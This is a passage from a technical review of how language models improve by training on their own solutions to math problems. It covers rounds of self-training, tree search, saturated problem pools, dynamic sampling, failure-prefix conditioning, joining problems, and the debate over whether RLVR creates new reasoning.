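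Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaMath Almost Zero*, came closer to using up their pool. They used the same set of about 15,000 training problems from GSM8K and MATH in every round. They generated solutions with Monte Carlo tree search instead of sampling whole solutions independently. The search builds solutions step by step and concentrates on the partial solutions that look most promising. They built ten search trees for each problem and counted it as solved if any path in any tree reached the right answer.

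By that standard, the 7-billion-parameter model DeepSeekMath solved 83.93 percent of the MATH training problems in the first round, 93.73 percent in the second and 95.61 percent in the third. On GSM8K, the figure rose from 97.24 to 99.94 percent. But on the MATH test set, the model improved unevenly across subjects and difficulty levels in the third round, and its performance on the easier problems declined. Chen, Liao and colleagues gave this as their reason for stopping.

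They believed that keeping the same 15,000 problems had limited the method, and proposed collecting new ones automatically from the internet. Their results suggest that the share of a pool solved, or coverage, is a poor guide to how much a model can improve by training on it. After three rounds, the general-purpose model Llama 3 had solved 94.50 percent of the MATH training problems, almost as many as DeepSeekMath. Without search, though, it answered only 36.8 percent of the MATH test problems correctly, compared with 53.6 percent for DeepSeekMath. The gap between the models had grown from 14.5 points at the start to 16.8. Solving a problem once in a large search is also very different from solving it reliably, so the models could probably still have learned from many of the covered problems.

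### More rounds or more samples

If later rounds add little, developers could instead collect more solutions from the original model and train once. Singh and colleagues tested this on MATH by drawing three times the usual number of samples in a single round. The resulting model scored 40.3 percent. The ordinary loop scored 41.0 percent after two rounds, with only two thirds as many samples, and 41.9 percent after three.

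A later round has the advantage of starting from a model with higher pass rates. For a problem with a pass rate of 0.01, tripling the samples from 32 to 96 raises the chance of at least one success from 28 to 62 percent. If a round of training multiplies the odds of success by four, as in the made-up pool, the next 32 samples have a 72 percent chance. Since 62 and 72 percent are fairly close, a small difference in final accuracy is unsurprising. The difference could also be partly luck, since random variation may explain why the pool of 4,000 problems scored lower than the pool of 2,000 in the pool-size test.

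Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, compared rounds against a single large batch more carefully, with a growing pool of problems. Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, wrote short programs and tried to predict their output. A program joined the pool if the model got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The correct answers came from running the programs. The pool grew from 300 programs to 900 and then 2,100, and each round started again from the original model and trained it on the whole pool.

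On a new test of 2,340 programs, accuracy rose from 8.3 percent before training to 8.7, 13.8 and 16.7 percent after successive rounds. Training once on 2,100 programs that the original model had written and got wrong gave 14.6 percent. Training in rounds therefore scored 2.1 points higher, but the interval runs from −0.2 to 4.6, so the advantage could be zero. It also used 57 percent more training steps. The benefit of a larger pool was a little clearer, since a single training run scored 12.4 percent with 900 programs, 2.2 points less than with 2,100.

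Schröder's loop trains on the correct output, even for programs whose output the model never predicted correctly. In STaR and ReST-EM, the model normally has to solve a problem before it can train on it. Schröder's experiment is therefore better evidence about the value of additional problems than about what happens when a model cannot solve the ones it has.

### Stopping at the wrong answer keys

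In *rStar-Math*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the loop on a far larger pool, 747,000 mathematics problems with final answers. The problems ranged from grade-school exercises to olympiad level, and most came from public collections. The team had GPT-4 write additional competition problems modelled on existing ones.

Guan and colleagues also used tree search. At each step, the model wrote a line of reasoning together with Python code, and the search discarded steps whose code did not run. They then checked complete solutions against the answer key. Steps that often led to correct answers earned higher scores, and for each solved problem, the two correct solutions with the highest average step scores went into the training set. In each round, they used these data to train two models: a solver with 7 billion parameters, always starting from the same base model, and a reward model that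 rates how promising each step is.

The accuracy columns below show the new solver's performance without search. The base model scored 58.8 percent on MATH and 21.8 percent on Olympiad Bench, a set of olympiad-level problems outside the training pool.

| Round | Model generating solutions | Rollouts per problem | All problems solved | Olympiad-level problems solved | New solver on MATH | New solver on Olympiad Bench |
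|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct (236 billion parameters) | 8 | 60.17% | 20.99% | 69.6% | 34.7% |
| 2 | Round 1 solver | 16 | 66.60% | 56.04% | 73.6% | 39.0% |
| 3 | Round 2 solver and reward model | 16 | 77.86% | 62.16% | 75.8% | 44.1% |
| 4 | Round 3 solver and reward model | 16, then 64 or 128 more on unsolved problems | 90.25% | 80.58% | 78.4% | 47.1% |

The solver was still improving when the loop ended. It gained 2.6 points on MATH in the fourth round, slightly more than the 2.2 points it gained in the third. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, its correct answers rose from five to eight. On GSM8K, however, every round's solver scored below the base model's 91.6 percent, even though search had solved more than 96 percent of the grade-school problems in the pool from the start.

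Guan and colleagues ended the loop after the fourth round because they judged the remaining problems to be of low quality. About 73,000 were still unsolved, many of them written by GPT-4. They checked a random sample of 20 by hand and found that the answer key was wrong for 19.

The errors are unsurprising given how the synthetic problems got their answers. GPT-4 attempted each new problem ten times, and the problem stayed in the pool if at least three solutions agreed. A model can easily make the same mistake in three of ten attempts, especially on a hard problem.

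A sample of 20 problems is too small to justify discarding all 73,000 leftovers. Even if 95 percent of them had wrong keys, about 3,600 would have correct ones, almost half the size of the MATH training set. A 95 percent confidence interval for the share of wrong keys runs from about 75 percent to almost 100 percent, so as many as 18,000 could have correct keys. These would be the most useful problems in the pool for a stronger solver, because they had remained unsolved after more search than any others. Finding them would have required checking answers by hand or with a better model.

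Guan and colleagues removed synthetic problems on which fewer than half of the solutions were correct, to reduce noise from wrong answer keys. This filter cannot distinguish a problem with a wrong key from a difficult problem with a right one, so it probably also removed some good problems that the model had solved in some attempts.

### Several changes at once

Conditions changed in every round, so the rising coverage in the table isn't necessarily the result of a steadily improving solver. Between the first and second rounds, coverage of olympiad-level problems rose from 20.99 to 56.04 percent. The second-round solver was weaker on standard tests than the 236-billion-parameter model it replaced, scoring 69.6 percent on MATH against 75.3 percent. However, it needed little enough compute to run with twice as many rollouts and more candidate steps at each point, and it had already trained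 on solutions to much of the pool.

In the third round, the search began to use the reward model. In the fourth, it used many more rollouts on unsolved problems, considered twice as many candidate steps and was repeated with different random seeds. Generating the fourth round's data took a week, up from three days in each of the two previous rounds. Guan and colleagues credit the additional search with raising olympiad-level coverage from 62.16 to 80.58 percent. They did not run the same search with the previous solver, so it is unknown how much the better models contributed.

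One test separates the effect of the reward model from that of the solver. With search at test time, the complete system improved from 75.2 percent on MATH in the first round to 89.4 percent in the fourth. Keeping the first solver and upgrading only the reward model raised the score to 87.0 percent. Most of the improvement could therefore come from better scoring of partial solutions, without a better solver.

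Another test compared two ways of obtaining the training solutions. A new solver trained on two correct solutions per problem, sampled at random from the third-round solver, scored 72.4 percent on MATH. Training on solutions from tree search gave 78.4 percent. The 6-point difference is larger than the solver's combined gain in the last two rounds. Both training sets drew on the same 747,000 problems, but tree search may have solved more of them than random sampling did, so the quality of the solutions may not account for the whole difference.

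Singh and colleagues had seen something similar with PaLM 2. A small version of the model learned more from a larger version's solutions to the MATH problems than from its own. They thought this was probably because the larger model had solved more of the problems. The small model had therefore missed much of what it could have learned from the pool when it trained on its own solutions.

*Phantom Gains*, a 2026 audit of self-improvement methods, reports that training on a model's own correct answers and training on an external teacher's solutions differed most on problems the original model rarely or never solved. Self-training loops made between zero and two of these problems solvable per run, while training on the teacher's solutions made eight to eleven solvable. A lack of solutions, rather than of questions, limited progress on these problems.

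None of the four projects from 2022 to 2025 included a control to test whether the limited supply of problems caused progress to level off. In such a control, developers would split a loop that had levelled off into two runs, one with fresh problems of suitable difficulty and one with the old pool, keeping the model, the search and the number of training steps the same. STaR added longer sums but had no comparison run on the old pool, and Guan and colleagues left collecting harder problems to future work. The plateaus in STaR, ReST-EM and AlphaMath could come from unsolved problems, overfitting, narrower outputs or faulty solutions in the training set, and in most cases probably come from several of these together.

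A small experiment by Strozzi (2026), *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, comes close to the missing control. It used a STaR-style loop in which a program generated new tasks for every round. The model saw a few examples of text before and after a transformation, such as reformatting a date, and had to write a program that performed it. An exact checker then ran the model's program on further examples. A task counted as solved if at least one of eight attempts was correct.

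Gains still shrank between rounds. Averaged over four independent runs, success on 200 easier test tasks rose by 7.2 points in the first round and 1.9 in the second. On 200 harder tasks, it rose by 5.1 and then 2.8 points. The model still failed nearly half of the easier tasks, so the slowdown there was not due to scores nearing the maximum. Returns can therefore diminish even when problems are not reused. Strozzi attributes the slowdown to the model running out of solutions it could already reach. The evidence covers only two rounds with one 4-billion-parameter model. The new tasks came from the same generator at the same difficulty, so the experiment did not test whether making them harder as the model improved would have worked better.

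### From rounds to continuous updates

Singh and colleagues worked in rounds because they considered online reinforcement learning, which requires repeatedly sampling from the model and updating it, to need too much computation for models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. Rounds let them generate a large batch of solutions with a fixed model and fine-tune in a separate step.

The disadvantage of retraining in rounds is that the training data come from an outdated model. Problems can become saturated, or solvable for the first time, during fine-tuning, but the data don't reflect this until the model next generates solutions, which in rStar-Math took days. In late 2024, *B-STaR* described a shift towards more dynamic, online self-improvement, but noted that researchers still did not understand why models often stagnated after a few rounds. To counter this stagnation, it adjusted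 the sampling settings between rounds so that the model kept producing varied solutions and the filter kept selecting good ones.

The rStar research moved to online RLVR within a year, and most of the field has since done the same. *rStar2-Agent* (2025) trains a 14-billion-parameter model in several stages of reinforcement learning, using a variant of GRPO. Frequent updates give the developers current pass rates.

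*Question Begets Question* (2026) found that models stopped improving both when they trained on a fixed pool and when they trained on new problems. A model trained with GRPO on a fixed pool reached 13.65 percent on separate competition problems after 200 updates, then fell to 12.08 percent by update 500, even as it got better at the pool. A second run used 6,000 generated problems, each only once, and its best result did not improve over the last 1,800.

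## Reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems

Online reinforcement learning keeps sampling from the whole pool, so developers can track how much of it is saturated. Late in Xu and colleagues' run of Qwen3-4B-Base on 12,000 MATH problems, the model solved about 75 percent of the problems on all eight rollouts and 5 percent on none, so only about a fifth still gave mixed results.

Eight rollouts are a lenient test of mastery. If the model's pass rate on a problem is 0.9, it gets all eight right 43 percent of the time, and if the pass rate is 0.95, it does so 66 percent of the time. The 75 percent therefore includes problems that the model still sometimes gets wrong. A problem that looks saturated on one pass may be informative on the next, so the set of problems in the remaining fifth changes from pass to pass.

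### Saturation in a larger model and in other tasks

A strong model can already solve most problems in a pool on every attempt before training on it begins. Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *MagicBeanStalk*, pooled about 78,000 mathematics problems from collections widely used for RLVR. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, eight attempts at each problem. It solved about 81.5 percent of the problems every time, never solved 6.3 percent, and had mixed results on the remaining 12.2 percent, or roughly 9,500 problems.

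The share of problems the model never solves depends heavily on how long its responses can be. On a harder subset of the problems, raising the limit on each response from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens (fragments of text) cut this share from 33.1 to 10.6 percent, so about two thirds of the problems that had seemed impossible only needed a longer response. Switching models while keeping the limit fixed moved 32.3 percent of the problems between the three groups.

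A pool can also become more informative during training. In *Selective Rollout* (2026), an agent learned household tasks in a simulated environment. The share of uninformative groups averaged 42 percent and drifted downward. Early on, most of those groups contained only failures, and many became mixed as the agent began to succeed. In the mathematics pools, the model could already solve many problems at least some of the time, so results mainly shifted from mixed to uniform success.

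*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested whether a model has nothing to learn from problems on which all its attempts get the same result. It trained a small model on 190 MATH problems that the model had solved in either all of 512 attempts or none. As expected from the GRPO formula, the advantages vanished, and the penalty for drifting from the reference model dominated the updates.

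### Dynamic sampling and its cost

Uninformative groups also shrink the useful part of each batch, which makes updates noisier. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced dynamic sampling to prevent this. The training program keeps drawing problems until mixed groups fill the batch.

As the pool saturates, fewer problems are informative, so filling a batch takes more candidates. Xu and colleagues used batches of 256 problems. Filling one takes about 512 candidates when half of the pool is informative and 1,280 when a fifth is. In the second case, with eight rollouts per candidate, the model writes 10,240 solutions and trains on 2,048 of them. If 12.2 percent of the pool were informative, the share that Lu and colleagues measured, filling a batch would take about 2,100 candidates.

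Dynamic sampling also uses up the pool faster. One pass through the 12,000 problems would supply 47 batches if all of them were informative, but only about nine if a fifth were. Problems would then start to repeat after about nine updates, so heavy repetition could cause overfitting earlier in training.

Published training curves often don't show the extra sampling because they count updates. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that the number of sampling steps is normally a multiple of the number of updates. Its example is five sampling steps per update, which matches a pool where one-fifth of the problems are informative. The average ratio over a whole run can be much lower. In *Follow the Mixed Groups* (2026), dynamic sampling used 1.62 times as many rollouts as plain GRPO.

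Developers can save some of these rollouts by predicting which problems will be uninformative. GRESO predicts this from past results. In the same comparison, it used 1.28 times as many rollouts as GRPO and scored an average of 45.5 percent, against 46.2 percent for dynamic sampling. But past results go out of date as the model improves. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) found that selection based on past results alone increasingly admitted problems that were no longer useful.

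Dynamic sampling requires more rollouts, but Yu and colleagues reported that it barely affected their total training time, because the longest responses determine how long each round of generation takes and the model needed fewer updates. Adding it raised their 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 42 to 50 percent, the largest single gain in their recipe. They added it last, on top of several other changes, so it might have helped less by itself.

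Other tests of dynamic sampling have been less favourable. In *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 71.2 percent with plain GRPO and 70.6 percent with dynamic sampling. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling held accuracy back after about step 75. Its explanation is doubtful because it describes the method as removing correct responses from a group, whereas *DAPO* discards whole groups.

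Finding the few remaining failures may not be enough to improve a model much. Xu and colleagues took a partly trained 4-billion-parameter model and kept only the 7,200 MATH problems that it solved on every rollout. They then sampled up to 32 rollouts per problem to find a wrong answer to learn from. The model's average over six benchmarks rose only from 22.2 to 22.6 percent.

### Old problems against fresh ones

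Saturation and slower progress tend to occur together, but a longer run could also stall for other reasons. Kim and colleagues separated the effect of saturation from these other causes by training copies of the same model on different sets of problems. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, already succeeded on 82.6 percent of its attempts at the MATH training problems, and 61 percent of those problems were saturated.

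Each copy was tested on five mathematics benchmarks of increasing difficulty. The fresh problems came from DeepScaleR, a harder collection than MATH, and the model solved each of them in 14 to 18 of 32 attempts.

| Training problems | Number of problems | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 0 | 40.6 |
| Full MATH training set | 7,500 | 40.9 |
| Saturated MATH problems with at least one failure | 2,147 | 40.7 |
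| Unsaturated MATH problems | 2,898 | 41.7 |
| Fresh problems of medium difficulty | 2,147 | 44.0 |
| Saturated problems, restarted from failures | 2,147 | 44.5 |
| Restarted problems plus unsaturated problems | 5,045 | 42.3 |

The run with fresh problems is the strongest evidence that the supply of new problems matters, because the projects from STaR to rStar-Math had no such control. It used the same starting model, training algorithm, number of problems and number of rollouts as the run on saturated problems, but gained 3.4 points instead of 0.1. If the model had reached the limit of its ability, or the algorithm had stopped working, fresh problems would not have helped.

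The run with restarted problems scored slightly higher, but it is weaker evidence about the supply of problems because it changed the exercise. It does show that developers can get around a shortage of new problems.

The comparison does not show why the fresh problems helped. They differed from the saturated ones in origin as well as in pass rate, and pass rates alone do not explain the results. The reported figures imply that the model's average pass rate on the 2,898 unsaturated MATH problems was between 55 and 60 percent, close to the ideal for GRPO, but training on them added only 1.1 points. These problems may have been a mixture of very easy and very hard ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that many of them quickly became saturated.

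Results on the individual benchmarks suggest that the kind of problem mattered too. On MATH500, whose questions resemble the old pool, training on the unsaturated MATH problems raised accuracy by 2.5 points, and training on the fresh problems raised it by 2.2. On the 2024 AIME, the fresh problems raised accuracy by 5.8 points, while the unsaturated MATH problems lowered it by 2.4. The AIME figures are noisy because the test has only 30 questions, but they fit the idea that the model learned something from the fresh problems, which came from a harder collection, that it did not learn from MATH.

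### Starting from the model's own mistakes

Kim and colleagues call their way of restarting saturated problems failure-prefix conditioning. Suppose a model solves the problem about Beth's cookies 127 times in 128, and its one failure begins by counting four batches of two dozen as eight cookies. Ordinary training would rarely produce that mistake again. The method makes the model start from it:

1. The model attempts each problem 128 times, and the developers keep one wrong solution for each problem that it solved between 121 and 127 times.
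2. They cut the wrong solution off after 10 percent of its length, after 20 percent, and so on up to 90 percent.
3. The model continues from each of these openings 32 times, which gives a pass rate for each opening. Longer openings usually make recovery harder.
4. The developers keep the opening whose pass rate is closest to 0.5, where the training signal is largest.
5. They train with a variant of GRPO as usual, except that every rollout begins with the question and the flawed opening. The model earns a reward only if it still reaches the right answer.

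Finding the failures and testing the openings took about 5.3 billion tokens. Kim and colleagues showed that developers could reduce this to about 0.75 billion by stopping the search once a failure appears and testing fewer openings. Developers can also skip the third and fourth steps and cut every wrong solution at its midpoint, which gave an average score of 44.3 percent, almost as good as choosing the opening by its pass rate.

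The method was about as good as using fresh problems, since its half-point lead is too small to mean much. The openings did not count toward the limit of 8,000 tokens per response, so the method's responses could be slightly longer. When Kim and colleagues counted the openings, its score fell to 44.3 percent. The fresh problems needed longer answers, and the score with them was 44.4 percent when the limit was 12,000 tokens.

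The two kinds of training had different effects, however. Kim and colleagues gave each model the first 30 percent of a wrong solution to problems from MATH500. Accuracy fell by 6.5 points for the model trained on flawed openings, by 12.0 points for the starting model and by 16.9 points for the model trained on fresh problems. But the model trained on flawed openings had learned to doubt earlier steps, so it also benefited less from correct ones. Given the first 30 percent of a correct solution, it gained 12.1 points, against 20.0 for the starting model.

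The method also had diminishing returns. The average score peaked at 44.5 percent after 600 updates, and another 600 updates with the same openings did not improve it. Kim and colleagues then collected new failures from the improved model and found 2,124 problems that it failed one to seven times in 128 attempts, almost as many as the first time. Training on these for 600 updates raised the best score to 45.0 percent, a gain of 0.5 points, compared with 3.9 from the first set of openings.

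Adding the unsaturated problems to the flawed openings lowered the score from 44.5 to 42.3 percent. This is inconvenient for developers, who would normally want to train on every problem that still gives a signal. Kim and colleagues think simple mixing diluted the benefit, perhaps because the unsaturated problems soon contributed little. They did not test other proportions or training on the two sets one after the other.

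### Joining two problems into one

Failure-prefix conditioning needs at least one wrong solution, so it could not use the 2,455 problems that the model solved in all 128 attempts. Xu and colleagues' Composition-RL can use them because it combines two problems into a new one.

In their worked example, the first problem asks for the sum of the values of *n* for which |2*n* − 7| = 3. The solutions are 2 and 5, so the answer is 7. The second asks the solver to simplify

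2((5*p* + 1) − 2*p* · 4) + (4 − 1 ÷ 3)(6*p* − 9),

which comes to 16*p* − 31. A language model joins them in three steps. It names the first answer *X*. It replaces a number in the second problem, here the 1 in 5*p* + 1, with *Y*. It then adds a sentence linking the two, "*Y* is 6 less than *X*." Since *X* is 7, *Y* is 1, and the answer to the joined problem is still 16*p* − 31. The original key can therefore check it, and nobody has to work out a new answer.

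A solver that gets *X*, the value from the first problem, wrong will almost always get the final answer wrong. In the rollouts that Xu and colleagues examined, only 0.43 percent reached the right final answer with the wrong value for the first problem. If a model solves each problem with probability 0.9, and its successes on the two are independent, it solves the joined problem with probability 0.81. The chance that a group of eight rollouts contains both correct and incorrect answers then rises from 57 to 81 percent.

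Multiplying pass rates helps less for problems the model has nearly mastered, but the link between problems also adds difficulty. In one evaluation, putting another easy problem first lowered accuracy on easy problems from 99.3 to 89.2 percent and raised the share with mixed results from 5.5 to 28.8 percent. Xu and colleagues examined 40 failures on joined problems whose two parts the model could solve separately. In 22 of them, the model went wrong at the link, for example by carrying over the wrong value.

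The training set pairs each of the 12,000 MATH problems, as the second part, with 20 randomly chosen first parts. After automatic checks removed faulty combinations, about 199,000 joined problems remained. The table shows average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks and two broader ones, with each model trained for the same number of updates. The last two columns show the average share of questions solved in at least one of several attempts, up to 32 depending on the benchmark.

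| Model | Original 12,000 (%) | 12,000 joined (%) | 199,000 joined (%) | Several attempts, original (%) | Several attempts, 199,000 joined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 28.1 | 30.3 | 31.4 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.2 | 33.6 | 34.9 | 52.8 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 37.5 | 40.9 | 41.8 | 60.4 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 29.2 | 40.7 | 39.7 | 59.2 | 61.4 |

Most of the improvement came from changing the problems rather than adding more. For the three smaller models, training on 12,000 joined problems produced 65 to 79 percent of the gain from training on 199,000. For the largest model, the smaller set worked slightly better.

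Two further tests on the 4-billion-parameter model show that combining problems helped only when the model had to work out the first answer and use it. When Xu and colleagues placed two problems side by side in one prompt, the average score was 24.8 percent, below the 28.1 percent from the original problems. When they joined the problems but gave the model the value of *X*, it scored 28.0 percent.

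Longer chains helped if the model built up to them. A model trained only on chains of three problems scored 29.8 percent, slightly below the 30.3 percent for chains of two. Xu and colleagues then trained a model on single problems until its performance levelled off, moved it to chains of two until it levelled off again, and finished with chains of three. Its average score rose from 28.1 to 34.4 and then 36.4 percent. The later stages added extra training, so these scores are not directly comparable with those in the table. But the model had stopped improving on single problems, so more training on them would probably not have produced an 8-point gain.

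### The result for the largest model

Xu and colleagues conclude that the benefit of joined problems grows with model size, reaching 10.5 points for the 30-billion-parameter model. That gain is largely due to a weak baseline. After training on the original problems, the 30-billion-parameter model scored 29.2 percent, less than the 8-billion-parameter model's 31.2 and far below the 14-billion-parameter model's 37.5. If its baseline had matched the 14-billion-parameter model's, the gain from the full set of joined problems would have been 2.2 points.

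Unlike the other three models, the largest is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network, about 3 billion parameters, for each token. Xu and colleagues suggest that this made it more sensitive to the details of training on a fixed budget. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because they repeated both of its runs with three random seeds and the scores on each benchmark varied by less than two points.

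The results with several attempts suggest that the baseline could solve many of the problems, but not reliably. With up to 32 attempts, it solved 73.3 percent of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 76.7 percent after training on joined problems. On a single attempt, the scores were 25.2 and 46.4 percent. Averaged over all the benchmarks, training on joined problems raised this model's score with several attempts by 2.2 points, the smallest gain of the four models. Joined problems seem to have made up for a training run that went badly on the original problems, which is useful but is not evidence that larger models benefit more from recycled problems. Without that model, the gains are 3.3, 3.7 and 4.3 points, a much gentler rise with size.

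### Learning from differences between correct solutions

Even when every solution to a problem is correct, some may be better than others. In *Learning from Saturated Data*, Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) looked for a training signal in these differences. They sampled eight solutions per problem from Qwen3-1.7B-Base and kept only the problems it solved all eight times.

They ranked the correct solutions in two main ways. In the first, the model compared its own solutions in pairs and chose the better one. The second ranked solutions by entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was about each next token, with the lowest-entropy solutions first. They then trained the model either to prefer the best solution to the worst or to give higher probabilities to higher-ranked solutions throughout the list.

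The method worked well on long sums of additions and subtractions. The starting model got 10.6 percent of the test sums right on a single attempt. Ordinary fine-tuning on its correct solutions raised this to 19.4 percent, and training on the full ranking by entropy raised it to 29.3 percent. When the training sums were shorter than the test sums, fine-tuning reached 14.6 percent and training on the ranking reached 22.4 percent. So training on saturated problems can improve performance on harder ones, even when the model only imitates its own correct answers.

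Some of these problems may not have been strictly saturated. In the first training set, the model's average accuracy was only 56 percent on the easiest sums and 7 percent on the hardest. A sum that it solved in all eight attempts could easily have had a true pass rate well below 1. The set of shorter sums is a better test because the model's average accuracy reached 93 percent on the easiest kind.

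On GSM8K, the results depended on who did the ranking:

| Method of ranking | Trained on best and worst (%) | Trained on full ranking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 67.7 | 64.6 |
| The model's own judgments | 69.3 | 55.4 |
| Low entropy | 71.2 | 70.5 |
| Judgments of a 30-billion-parameter model | 75.5 | 70.3 |

The starting model scored 67.8 percent. For the full ranking, using its own judgments was worse than using none, and they tended to disagree slightly with the larger model's. The best result relied on the larger model's judgment, so it did not come from the pool and the original model alone.

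The benefit almost disappeared for a version of the model that had already had instruction tuning (training to follow requests). This version started at 84.3 percent and scored 84.4 percent with the larger model's rankings and 82.1 percent with entropy. Instruction tuning already lowers entropy, so Hiss and colleagues think that lowering it further no longer improved the solutions. The finding matters for developers of reasoning models because their models have usually had a good deal of instruction tuning by the time their pools saturate.

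### How far reuse stretches a pool

Repeating problems works well while the model can still learn from them. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* fixed the total number of training examples and varied how many times each problem appeared. Models that saw each problem 25 times did about as well as models that saw 25 times as many problems once each. The problems had already been filtered by difficulty, so the result may not apply to a pool that the model has mostly mastered.

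Careful selection can also produce substantial gains from an old pool, even with a much larger model. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, 88 percent of the 78,000 problems were uninformative for gpt-oss-120b, which initially averaged 61.2 percent on eight mathematics benchmarks. Training on the full pool raised that average by 1.1 points, while training on the best filtered subset raised it by 5.8.

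Selection eventually runs out of problems, and the methods that rework saturated problems also have limits. Failure-prefix conditioning needs mistakes, and finding them takes more rollouts as they become rarer. Joining problems works partly because models are bad at carrying a result from one problem into the next, and training reduces that weakness. On the 40 failures that Xu and colleagues examined, the number of these errors fell from 22 to 7. Once a model carries results over reliably, joining two problems with pass rates of 0.99 gives a problem with a pass rate of 0.98, and only 15 percent of groups of eight rollouts would contain both correct and incorrect answers. Longer chains can lower the pass rate further, but they still consist of problems the model can already solve.

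The models trained on reworked problems had between 1.5 and 30 billion parameters. Developers could still find new problems of suitable difficulty for most of them, as Kim and colleagues did. They acknowledge that their method would matter most for frontier models, but they did not test it on any. If frontier models make fewer mistakes, and for different reasons, the gains could be smaller or larger than the 4 points in their experiment.

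Almost all the training problems were mathematical, and improvement did not always carry over to other subjects. Xu and colleagues' full set of joined mathematics problems raised the average on the two broader benchmarks, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, by 0.7 to 2.9 points. For the 4-billion-parameter model, joining physics problems to mathematics problems gave an overall average of 32.6 percent, compared with 29.5 percent for training on mathematics and then physics. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, however, training on mathematics barely improved programming or science, and larger models became worse at logic puzzles.

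## Is the limit the problems or the model?

When training starts, a model can be unable to solve many of the problems in its training pool. In *SPEED-RL*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2025) gave two models 50 attempts at each of 1,000 problems from DAPO-17k, a collection of about 17,000 mathematics problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on about 34 percent of the problems, and the 7-billion-parameter model did so on 25.8 percent.

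Some of these problems probably needed only more attempts, since a model with a 1 percent pass rate on a problem fails 50 times in a row 61 percent of the time. Others may have had wrong answer keys. Still, a loop that draws 24 rollouts per problem would learn nothing from most of these problems on any given pass.

SPEED-RL uses fewer attempts on such problems by generating each group of attempts in two stages. The model first makes four to eight attempts at a problem. If they all succeed or all fail, SPEED-RL skips the problem. Otherwise the model makes the remaining attempts, for a total of 24, and trains on all of them. Dynamic sampling makes the same kind of selection, but only after generating the full group.

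A hopeless problem then uses as few as four rollouts instead of 24, but the screen also filters out hard problems that the model can sometimes solve. A problem with a pass rate of 0.05 gets through a four-rollout screen 19 percent of the time, whereas a full group of 24 would contain a success 71 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues justify this tradeoff with a bound on the signal-to-noise ratio of a problem's update. For pass rates below 1/4 or above 3/4, they prove that the ratio is less than 4*Np*(1 − *p*), where *N* is the number of rollouts. With 24 rollouts and *p* = 0.01, the bound is 0.95, so the noise is larger than the signal.

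On average, models reached fixed accuracy targets 3.3 times as fast with the screen. That figure is provisional because Zhang and colleagues added a notice to the paper in September 2025 saying they were investigating an issue and the results might change. The screen only decides which problems to skip, so the model can only learn to solve the skipped problems by training on the others.

### Solutions the original model could not find

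Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case against this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after RLVR on pass@*k* in mathematics, programming and problems with images. In all three areas, the original models scored lower at small *k* but overtook the trained ones as *k* rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

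A made-up example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose the original model solves each of ten problems with probability 0.05, so its pass@1 is 5 percent and its pass@256 is almost 100 percent. Training raises the pass rate to 0.6 on eight problems and lowers it to zero on the other two. The trained model's pass@1 is 48 percent, but its pass@256 is only 80 percent.

In a run on 2,000 competition problems, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 steadily fell. Yue and colleagues tried six reinforcement learning algorithms, and the choice of algorithm made little difference. Raising the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 32 helped slightly, but the original model still scored higher at large *k*.

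On GSM8K, lucky guesses are too rare to explain the crossing, even though a model can guess the answer when it has hundreds of attempts. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. The original model had at least one properly reasoned solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25.

The stronger claim, that the original model could already produce all the trained model's reasoning, has weaker support. It rests partly on perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model, averaged over tokens. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the original model, but the test covered only two problems, with 16 solutions per model for each. Small differences per token also compound over a long solution. If a 1,000-token solution has a perplexity 1 percent higher under the original model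 than under the trained one, the original model is about 21,000 times less likely to write it.

A drop in pass@256 also doesn't show whether the model can no longer solve a problem or just solves it less often. If a problem's pass rate falls from 0.02 to 0.001, its pass@256 falls from 99 to 23 percent, although the model can still solve it. Chen and colleagues' counts of problems gained and lost, which showed some gains and more losses, have the same weakness.

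The main reply in 2025 came from the ProRL project, which argued that much longer training lets a model solve some problems that the original model cannot solve even with extensive sampling. ProRL covers mathematics, programming, science, instruction following and logic puzzles. Its second version also resets the reference model from time to time, so the model being trained can move further from where it started. But *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reports that even with longer training, the ProRL model plateaued after 3,000 steps.

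The clearest evidence that RLVR can build new solutions comes from an artificial task in which every step can be checked. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small model from scratch on rules for rewriting strings of letters. For example, one rule shortens *ae* to *c*, and another *bc* to *a*. The model then had to reduce long strings to a single letter, and earned a reward only for a correctly formatted solution with the right final letter. It could write at most 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the harder problems by applying the rules one at a time.

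The original model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, the model solved problems in both groups within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine rules, for example by going directly from *bae* to *a*. Such shortcuts became more common than single-rule steps only after about 12,500 training iterations, so most of the change would not have appeared in a shorter run.

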